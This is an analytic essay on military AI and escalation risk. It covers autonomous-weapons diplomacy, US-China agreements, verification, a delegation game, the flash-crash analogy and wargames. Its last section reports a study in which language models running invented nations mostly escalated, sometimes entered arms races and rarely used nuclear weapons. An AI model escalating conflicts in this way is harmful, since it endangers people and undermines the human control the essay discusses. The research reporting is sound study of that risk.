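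AI also makes attribution harder. Suppose investigators start with even odds that a particular rival cut power to a port, then find coding habits that are ten times as likely if the rival did it than if someone else did. Their confidence rises to about 91%. If anybody can have a model imitate those habits, the same clues might be only twice as likely, and confidence rises to only about 67%. A government that needs 90% before it retaliates can act in the first case but not in the second. Knowing which model the attackers used would not help much, because Iranian hackers have used American models, and Bessent complains of attacks that use Chinese models without saying that the Chinese government is behind them.

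Autonomous systems also give governments a new kind of plausible deniability. Governments have always been able to deny that an attack was theirs, but now they can admit that the system was theirs and deny that anyone intended the attack. This excuse may sometimes prevent a war, if it is true and the rival accepts it. However, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was true, and it loses its value once a government has used it falsely.

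A software agent ordered to map a port's network might accidentally disable a controller that also runs a hospital's power supply. Suppose each of 1,000 such agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of causing harm that the other side would treat as an act of war. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% in any week and over 99% in a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which they might not be. But a failure rate that looks excellent for one agent may be far too high for a thousand. Officials who rely on a weekly summary would also learn of the harm after the rival did.

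### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, although governments dispute how well machines can comply with it. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference of November 2026, but not on whether it would be binding. The conference left that question open and gave the experts until 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

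Support for new rules shrinks as the rules get stricter. Anews reports that in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution to negotiate some kind of instrument. Farge reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 states in Geneva wanted binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post summarising Guardian reporting, only 50 joined an Irish-led call for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

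Russia did most to weaken the outcome. *Росія не зняла заперечень* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussion while the Americans sought a text everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed binding rules and prefers to let each state impose its own controls. In September, American and Russian delegates had removed from a draft the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have applied to the officer who approves 180 targets an hour.

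RBC-Ukraine lists China among the states that support a new protocol or are ready to support one, but this may commit China to less than it seems. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so China could support a ban on such weapons and keep building almost any other autonomous weapon.

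Among American allies, Britain, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. The position of France and Germany is unclear. Bot Mutiny includes them in the Irish-led group, while RBC-Ukraine reports that they opposed new binding law, and both outlets cite the Guardian.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing a mandate, pointing out that governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize the weapons and discourage companies from making them, but it would not bind the states whose rivalry matters most here.

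### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have gone further with each other, though without much in writing. The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi added an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

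Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer, with the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

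Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a major military action. If the term means the start of a campaign, one presidential order could have covered all 13,000 targets in the war against Iran. If it means every strike on a crewed ship, the understanding would rule out the island's automatic missile batteries. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who only watches a screen.

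Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would make the incident channel more useful. For example, the two defence ministries could agree that an unexplained missile launch from an automatic battery requires a call within five minutes, and then practise making that call.

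### National rules

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive governs how the Pentagon decides what to build but does not ban any class of weapon.

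The Pentagon's 2023 directive on weapons autonomy is probably still in force, though it may have been replaced. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine, adds that a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapons autonomy. That deadline passed in early September. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an October guide to the Pentagon's plans, lists new offices and dates but no new directive. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

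The new targeting doctrine is even harder for a rival to interpret. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and NDTV reports that the only public version dates from 2018. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone would require clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. China learned from the press that the United States foresees completely autonomous systems, without any accompanying rules that might have made the news less alarming.

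Britain may loosen its position as well. Its 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, because they expected adversaries to ignore any such rule. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could use the report to justify the same step.

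Procurement is also moving faster than diplomacy. In his memorandum of 30 September, Hegseth calls for a path to the Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, among other equipment, by fiscal year 2028, which is also when the experts in Geneva should finish. The Army could still require an officer's approval for each shot, but by then it will have bought the equipment and trained the crews, and both make a ban harder to accept.

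### A company's limit

Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence work. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the original one on 25 September by two votes to one.

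The majority's reasoning matters for arms control. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges found that Anthropic could enforce its terms through the model's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not companies that openly build in safety restrictions.

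A rival would want the other side's weapons to have restrictions that the user cannot remove. The Pentagon treated such a restriction as a defect when Anthropic imposed one. It might accept the same restriction in a treaty, since a treaty would also bind China. But Anthropic's limit applied only to the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model, and the department could turn to competitors.

### What an inspector could check

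Arms inspectors are used to counting objects, but a missile battery that needs an officer's approval to fire may be physically identical to one that doesn't. Suppose a country has 400 batteries and has secretly removed the approval step from 20 of them. An inspector who examined 20 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the altered batteries. If the country has six hours' notice of the visit and can restore the approval step in five minutes, the chance falls to almost zero, even with more inspectors.

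Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Each side could deposit the fingerprints of its firing software with the other without revealing the software. After an incident, an inspector could compare the battery's software with the deposited fingerprint and check a tamper-resistant log of who approved the shot. The comparison would work only if the inspector could trust the device that reads out the software, and it would not cover weapons that the country had never declared. It would also prove only that the software was unchanged and would not show how it behaves.

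Limits on visible things are easier to check. The following comparison is a rough judgement about the island's missile batteries.

| Limit | What an inspector or satellite could check | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every shot | Logs, after the event | Seconds |
| The software has no automatic firing mode | Fingerprints of declared software | Minutes |
| No live tests of automatic firing | Activity at test ranges, unless the tests take place in simulation | A few weeks, to prepare a test |
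| No launcher without a radio link to a human | Antennas and receivers, though not whether anyone uses them | Weeks or months |
| No automatic batteries near the disputed island | Location of every battery of that type | Days |

The limits that most directly govern the decision to fire are the hardest to verify. A rival can check limits on where autonomous weapons operate without seeing the weapons' code. These limits also make a surprise less likely, though they do not keep a person involved in the decision to fire.

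### Whether such limits can last

The first argument against limits on autonomy is that they make armed forces slower when slowness may get their people killed. Neither side can be sure that the other is complying, and either can abandon the limits in seconds. Each side therefore has good reason to prepare for the other to break them, and its preparations look like a violation to the other side.

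The submarine rules of the 1930s support this argument. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were in a place of safety. Like human approval, the rule governed the use of a weapon that everyone was free to own. A submarine that surfaced to obey it became an easy target for guns and aircraft. Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States had all accepted the rule, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Secret cheating in peacetime is also a danger. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after joining.

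The best reply comes from the nuclear talks of the 1970s, where negotiators faced a similar problem with hidden capabilities. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. The second treaty, in 1979, closed the gap with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

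A similar rule could cover autonomous weapons. Once a country had tested a type of battery firing without human approval, every battery of that type would count as automatic, whatever software it had when inspected. The agreement could then limit how many such batteries each side had and where it put them. These tests would be harder to observe than missile tests were, because engineers can do much of their software testing indoors. But commanders might hesitate to rely in war on a firing mode tested only in simulation.

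The submarine example also sets a higher standard than controlled hybrid competition requires. The rule collapsed once the great powers were at war, and a limit on autonomy might well collapse then too. To keep a rivalry below open war, though, the limit only has to hold during the crisis beforehand. If both sides agree to keep their automatic batteries two days' travel from the island, either can break the agreement at any time, but satellites would give the other side up to two days to see the batteries coming and call the rival government.

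## Total algorithmic warfare and how it could come about

Two days of warning help only if both governments use them to step back. Otherwise, the rivalry could turn into total algorithmic warfare, which is open war between great powers in every domain and at machine speed. The war against Iran does not meet this definition, because Iran is not a great power and officers approved the strikes, at least officially. Software agents that attack a rival's power grid in peacetime do not meet it either, because nobody is fighting openly. A flash war that ministers stop after ten minutes would come close but not qualify, because total algorithmic warfare requires both sides to keep fighting.

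"Total" refers to the range of domains and decisions that machines handle. It does not mean that whole societies mobilise, as in the two world wars, or that either side wants to destroy the other. People could still start such a war, choose its aims and try to end it, but they could not follow the individual attacks and counterattacks.

### Hyperwar, intelligentized warfare and the battlefield singularity

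Hyperwar is the established term closest to total algorithmic warfare. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, traces its present meaning to a 2017 treatise by John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, by Husain and Allen, defines it as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of individual decisions almost instantly. Under this definition, two small states could fight a hyperwar entirely in the air. Husain later widened the term to "conflict and competition", which also covers automated rivalry in peacetime. He had a commercial interest in the idea, because he founded the AI company SparkCognition, whose press published the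 book on hyperwar.

"Intelligentized warfare" is an official Chinese term for an era of warfare centred on AI. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that Chinese theorists place this era after those of cold weapons, firearms, mechanisation and "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare includes economic, cyber and psychological pressure below the threshold of open war, so the term could apply to controlled hybrid competition as well as total algorithmic warfare.

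The battlefield singularity is a threshold in the speed of combat. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2016 that fighting would become too fast for the human brain, and people would have to leave most decisions to machines. Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, attributes this passage to China's defence ministry, but his footnote names Chen, so the passage is better evidence of Chen's view than of official policy. Chen expected people to be on the loop, mostly watching and occasionally intervening. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whom Bariiev also quotes, imagines AI directing swarms across a whole battlefield and considers this decades away, if it happens at all. One front in a regional war could pass the threshold while the great powers stayed at peace.

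### What Chinese and Russian military writers expect

Puranen and Kukkola compared Chinese and Russian military writing from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified six core Chinese assumptions about AI and seven Russian ones. Writers in both countries expect AI to link sensors to weapons more quickly, robots to do more of the fighting, and whoever masters the technology first to gain a decisive advantage. Both groups also compare their own forces with American ones and fear falling behind.

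Chinese and Russian writers disagree about the role of people in command. Many Chinese writers expect commanders and AI to form a "hybrid intelligence", in which the commander sets broad objectives and the system proposes plans. Russian writers usually give AI a supporting role and rarely endorse such a merger. They also say less about how AI would change military organisation, whereas Chinese writers expect loose groups of people and small unmanned systems to replace many traditional units and expensive platforms.

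Chinese writers tend to treat AI as a chance to leap ahead of the United States. Russian writers worry more that it will help an enemy find and destroy Russia's nuclear forces or kill its leaders in a first strike, though they also hope it will give Russia a cheap way to offset Western strengths. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain some of this difference.

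Even the bolder Chinese forecasts do not clearly place total algorithmic warfare by 2040. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expect the current phase, in which AI does routine work such as intelligence analysis, to peak by 2030. They expect drones and small swarms to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and machines to command whole formations at an unspecified later date. Russian authors writing in the early 2020s expected autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, so they would arrive in roughly the 2030s.

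Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University expects robots to make limited wars between great powers easier to control, because the two sides could fight at sea or in deserts with few people nearby. This fits the view of Kunertova's experts that governments respond more to casualties than to automation. But Pang also expects cheaper wars to lower the threshold for using force. With more wars, the losing side would more often be tempted to attack the ports, factories and command posts that support the robots, where people work.

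These writings are an imperfect guide to policy. China has not published a strategy for military AI, and Russia's armed forces do not always prepare for the wars its theorists describe. The writings still matter because American planners read them as evidence of what their rivals will do, and Chinese and Russian planners read American writings the same way.

### From faster sensing to machines answering machines

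Better sensors could be the first step toward total algorithmic warfare. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones and algorithms might track mobile missile launchers almost in real time, while sensors in narrow seas listen for submarines. Physical obstacles could stop this. A launcher can move while the attacker is still passing its location to a missile crew, and decoys are much cheaper than launchers. Underwater sensors have limited power and communicate poorly.

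Better sensors change how long people have to decide. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to reach the island. If the garrison detects it after six minutes, the commander has four minutes left, but if better sensors detect it after one minute, she has nine. Horowitz points out that AI could give commanders more time in this way. The claimant's sensors reduce her time, because they can find the garrison's launchers within minutes and force her to use or move them. Better protection for the launchers would help her more than a faster decision, because if enough of them can survive the first attack, she can wait to find out what is happening.

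Where protection is too expensive or too slow to build, armed forces may have officers supervise weapons instead of approving each attack, a shift from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives the usual reason, that a rival who removes the human step will act at machine speed while everyone else waits for a person. Poor test results could stop this change, because armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz considers the difficulty of validating AI a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, add that fully autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. Testing is a weaker obstacle once a war has begun, because people also die while armed forces wait for better results.

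Commanders can't supervise a weapon when they lose the link to it, so they may authorise it in advance to fire. The Soviet Union designed a nuclear system called Perimeter along these lines. By most accounts, if it detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Political leaders have strong reason to resist such arrangements because they want to keep their options open in a crisis. They can also limit any authority they give. The island's batteries might have permission to fire only at missiles, only within 30 kilometres and only for six hours, after which a minister would have to renew it.

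Finally, machines on both sides respond to one another. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, whose software has a fraction of a second to evade or counterattack. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could start an exchange of fire. Neither side could test the interaction beforehand because neither has the other's software. Keeping the swarms farther apart would help, as would a rule that automatic systems may shoot down incoming weapons but not attack whatever launched them. In the island incident, this rule would have stopped the garrison's network from passing the fishing vessel's coordinates to the missile battery.

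None of these steps makes the next one inevitable, and the sequence can start in the middle. In a war that begins with human approval for every strike, commanders could start authorizing strikes in advance as soon as jamming cuts their links. A flash war would become total algorithmic warfare only if the two governments chose to continue after the first exchange.

### The delegation game

A government's willingness to take these steps depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two great powers each choose between keeping human approval and delegating. If both keep approval, each gets 3 points. If both delegate, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both have less time to correct mistakes. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each power that delegates also loses *c* points to accidents. The numbers are illustrative, and the first payoff in each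 cell belongs to the power choosing the row.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *c* |
| Delegate | 4 − *c*, 0 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If the rival keeps approval, delegating is better when 4 − *c* is more than 3, which means *c* is below 1. If the rival delegates, delegating is better when 2 − *c* is more than 0, which means *c* is below 2. So when *c* is below 1, both powers delegate whatever the other does, and each gets at most 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both kept approval. When *c* is between 1 and 2, each power does best by matching the other, so mutual approval and mutual delegation are both stable. When *c* is above 2, both keep approval whatever the other does.

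When the loss from accidents, *c*, is between 1 and 2, a government's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to delegate. If that probability is *p*, delegating is worth 4 − *c* − 2*p* on average and keeping approval is worth 3 − 3*p*, so delegating is better when *p* is greater than *c* − 1. If *c* is 1.2, the government should delegate if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If *c* is 1.8, that chance must be over 80%. Reassurance about the rival can therefore prevent delegation when accidents do moderate harm, but not when they do little.

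Robert Work described a similar choice in 2016, while still in office. He said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events moved faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But according to Altmann and Sauer, he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force Washington to reconsider.

Beliefs about accidents matter as much as beliefs about the rival. Suppose a government that delegates really loses 1.5 points to accidents, but one government believes the loss is only 0.8. That government delegates. Its rival knows the true figure but now does better by delegating too, scoring 0.5 instead of 0. Each ends up with 0.5 points instead of 3 because one was overconfident. Horowitz argues that people tend to overestimate a new technology at first and may underestimate it later, once they have seen it fail. If he is right, governments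 are most likely to make this mistake while the systems are new and accidents are frequent.

In the game, only a power's own accidents reduce its payoff, although a battery that fires by mistake also harms the other side. Adding this harm would not change either power's choice, because each suffers from its rival's accidents whatever it chooses, but it would make mutual delegation even worse than it is in the table.

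Flash war does change the choice, because it requires automated systems on both sides. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the risk of flash war lowers each power's payoff by another 2 points if both delegate. Delegating alone still yields more than mutual restraint, at 3.5 against 3. But delegating against a rival that has already delegated yields −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. Each power would like to delegate first and leave the other to hold back, as in a game of chicken. Two governments that fear flash war could therefore still race to automate, each expecting the other to give way.

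### What the flash crash shows about flash war

The idea of flash war borrows from the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US stock and futures regulators found that the major indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Their report concluded that market manipulation did not cause the plunge. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's account of a program that one firm used to hedge its investments by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth around $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m.

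Other programs made the fall worse. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This kept trading volume high even though there were few buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

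At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but could not complete them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices stabilised. The program that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause gave buyers time to return, so it worked without anyone identifying the program or switching it off.

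The crash supports one part of the flash war argument. Automated systems that each follow sensible rules can produce a result that none of their owners wants, and can do so before people understand what is happening. Altmann and Sauer give a slower example from 2011, in which two sellers' pricing programs responded to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one seller eventually corrected the price.

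But the analogy is weak on how such events end. No authority can halt the weapons of two great powers the way the exchange could stop every trader at once. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low prices encouraged investors to buy, which helped reverse the crash, whereas a country whose radar has been damaged has a reason to fire its weapons before it loses them too.

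Some differences make a flash war less likely than a stock-market flash crash. Trading programs interact constantly, whereas rival armed forces can keep their automatic systems apart. Many attacks are also slower than trades. A cyberattack can travel as fast as a trade, but a missile takes minutes to arrive and a warship takes hours or days. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly raised false alarms, once because somebody had accidentally loaded a training tape. People had time to check because ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers several hours.

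Rivals could try to copy the trading pause by programming their batteries to stop firing after one salvo until an officer released them. If only one side did this, the other might use the pause to destroy the paused batteries. The five-second trading halt avoided that problem because it applied to everyone at once. An agreed military pause would have to start automatically on both sides, since even a good crisis channel is too slow for an exchange that lasts seconds.

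### How rare errors add up

Rival automated systems could meet so often that even a tiny risk of escalation per encounter would become serious. Suppose they have 1,000 encounters a day, such as a drone approaching a ship's defences or one side's software probing the other's network, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unintended escalation. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one escalation over a year's 365,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999999^365,000, or about 31%.

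If a human or technical check catches 90% of the errors before they do harm, the risk of escalation falls to one in ten million per encounter and about 4% per year, which still adds up to about 40% over 14 years. Without the check, at least one escalation in that time would be almost certain.

A crisis could undo much of the benefit. Suppose encounters rise to 10,000 a day for 30 days, and tired officers catch only half the errors. The chance of an unintended escalation in that month would be about 14%, more than three times the risk in a whole calm year when officers catch more errors. The escalation would also come when both governments were most inclined to see it as deliberate.

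Assuming that errors are independent could overstate or understate the risk. If the same software fault affects every battery, the errors may occur together. More years might then pass without an error, but a bad day could produce dozens, and a rival would find it hard to believe that 30 batteries had fired by accident.

Nobody knows the real risk per encounter, and measuring it would be very difficult. To be 95% confident that it was no higher than one in a million, an armed force would need about three million encounters without an escalation. At 1,000 a day this would take more than eight years, during which both sides would keep changing their software. Simulations could generate that many encounters faster, but they would have to represent the rival's systems correctly. Experiments in which AI models play out crises can show how particular models tend to behave, but they cannot measure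 this risk.

### First strikes and slow commanders

Horowitz explains how fast conventional war could also lead countries to adopt riskier nuclear policies. Fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner, as Horowitz notes in NTI's *Risky Business*. Leaders might fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or being killed in an attack before they could make one. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack rather than after it lands, or allow subordinates to fire without further orders. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous.

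He does not think this outcome is inevitable. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and their armed forces want firm control over their most destructive weapons. Commanders also have good reason to distrust early-warning algorithms, which would have to learn mainly from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. He concludes that the risk depends mostly on second-strike capability, since a government has little reason to let machines hurry its decisions unless it fears that its nuclear forces would not survive an attack. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet to test this.

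Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic. They argue that autonomous swarms would be cheap, would put no soldiers at risk and would be hard to stop, so whoever attacked first would have an advantage. A small drone could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that could be enough to damage an antenna or kill a leader. Even if an attacker doubted that it could disarm its rival, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and they wrote in support of a ban. Their argument about incentives does not depend on their support for a ban, but they assume that defences against swarms will remain poor, which is uncertain.

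Sceptics can answer that slow human commanders still set the pace of wars. A fleet needs days to cross an ocean however quickly its software chooses targets. Leaders decide when to open a new front, wait for an ally or pause for talks. Software helped American forces strike Iran quickly, but the fighting continued for months. If Horowitz is right that leaders avoid limiting their own options, they will probably also keep the largest decisions for themselves.

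This is a good argument against the idea that a war between great powers would be over in minutes, but it is less reassuring about how one might start. Ministers could control the pace of a campaign over several months and still have no control over the two seconds in which the island's network classifies forty drones as an attack. In an article on automating the military decision cycle, Johnson argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. He also believes that AI makes human involvement more important, because machines are poor at the judgements that strategy requires. On this view, people would still set the direction of the war but would often be responding to situations that machines had created.

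### What would keep the war from being total

A military that chooses targets faster also uses up its weapons faster. Suppose a great power has 3,000 long-range missiles, builds three a day and uses one per strike. If its officers approve 50 strikes a day, the stock lasts about 64 days. If software finds targets for 300 strikes a day, it lasts about ten. After that, the country can fire only three missiles a day, however good its algorithms are. Stocks of cheap drones would last longer because factories can make more of them, but most of these drones could not sink a large ship 1,000 kilometres away.

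Husain and Allen expect autonomous forces to simplify supply because robots need little besides energy and ammunition. Robots do not need food or field hospitals, but energy and ammunition are already among the hardest things to deliver in a war, and small drones have especially limited power. Data centres also need large amounts of electricity, so a side that lost part of its grid might have to choose between running its planning software and keeping factories open.

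Jamming encourages armed forces to build weapons that can act without a link to a human operator, but it also breaks the links between machines. If the drones in a swarm cannot communicate, they cannot easily divide up targets or report which ones they have hit. Heavy jamming could therefore disrupt a coordinated machine-speed attack, leaving hundreds of drones to act separately, and several might attack the same target.

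The data would also get worse as the war went on. Enemies would change their tactics, paint and radio signals, and destroyed sensors would leave gaps in coverage. Bariiev quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that methods of fighting in Ukraine change every month and that falling behind by a few weeks increases losses. Software can adapt, but it needs examples of the new tactics, which people may have to interpret. Periods of very fast fighting might alternate with slower ones in which both sides repaired their systems and retrained their models.

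Nuclear weapons are another limit on the war. A conventional attack on satellites, radars or command posts could damage systems that a country also uses for its nuclear forces, and its leaders might take this for the start of a nuclear attack. Great powers that understood the danger would leave some targets alone, so the war would be less than total. If they attacked those targets, the war might become nuclear, and algorithms for choosing conventional targets would no longer matter much.

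An algorithm can rank targets by how much their loss would hurt the enemy, but only after people have decided what the war is for. Holding the island, punishing the rival and forcing a change of government would each require a different ranking. People also have to decide which terms they would accept and whether to believe the other side's offer. Even after both sides agreed to stop, if jamming had cut off the weapons, a ceasefire order could not reach them, and both countries might go on losing ships until the weapons' advance authority to fire expired or their ammunition ran out.

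## What wargames and simulations show about escalation

Great powers have never fought each other with automated weapons, so researchers study the possibility through wargames, survey experiments and simulations with language models. A wargame can produce moves that its designer never thought of, but one game is poor evidence of how often they would happen. For example, a single game could easily end in escalation even if the true chance were one in five. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. This isolates the effect of one detail, but participants don't face an opponent who responds. Researchers can use language models to play out a crisis thousands of times at little cost, but the results show how those models behave under the instructions they were given and are only indirect evidence about governments or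 weapons.

### Games and surveys with people

People seem to retaliate less when they lose an uncrewed machine than when they lose a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had groups of national security professionals play versions of the same crisis in which a rival shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that lost a drone chose milder responses. Each group produced only one outcome, so the comparison has far fewer independent results than players.

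Two incidents in 2019 fit this pattern. In June, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off strikes because killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later the United States bombed the militia it blamed. The incidents differed in other ways, so they are weak evidence for the games' findings.

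The response to an attack can depend on the means used as well as the harm caused. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, asked members of the American public how the United States should respond to attacks by different means. Respondents were less willing to support force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. This qualifies the view of Kunertova's experts that governments respond to effects. Both could be right if deaths matter most and the means matter when the damage is similar. The survey's main weakness is that its respondents would not make the actual decision and did not have to consider a rival's next move.

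At Kunertova's workshop, policy experts and scholars considered how NATO might answer a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Economic sanctions seemed too slow for an immediate reply, and the participants agreed that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory would be unacceptable. They also thought that enemy troops nearby would be more escalatory than a swarm attack. But they faced no opponent and chose only for NATO, while a real crisis would depend as much on how Moscow interpreted NATO's choice.

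A RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), came closer to testing automated forces against each other. Its players faced a future Pacific crisis in which the United States, China and other countries had widely deployed AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The study also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. However, RAND played only one game, and people had to decide how the imagined machines would behave. The game shows that a group of experts could reach inadvertent escalation by plausible steps, but not how likely that is.

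People also escalate without automated weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in the AI-race game *Intelligence Rising*, the side losing the race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. They relied on memory and had no control group that played a different kind of contest.

### The first games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers had five language models run eight invented nations over 14 turns, starting from calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. Most models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Because no people played the same game, the study could not show whether the models were more aggressive than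 human leaders.

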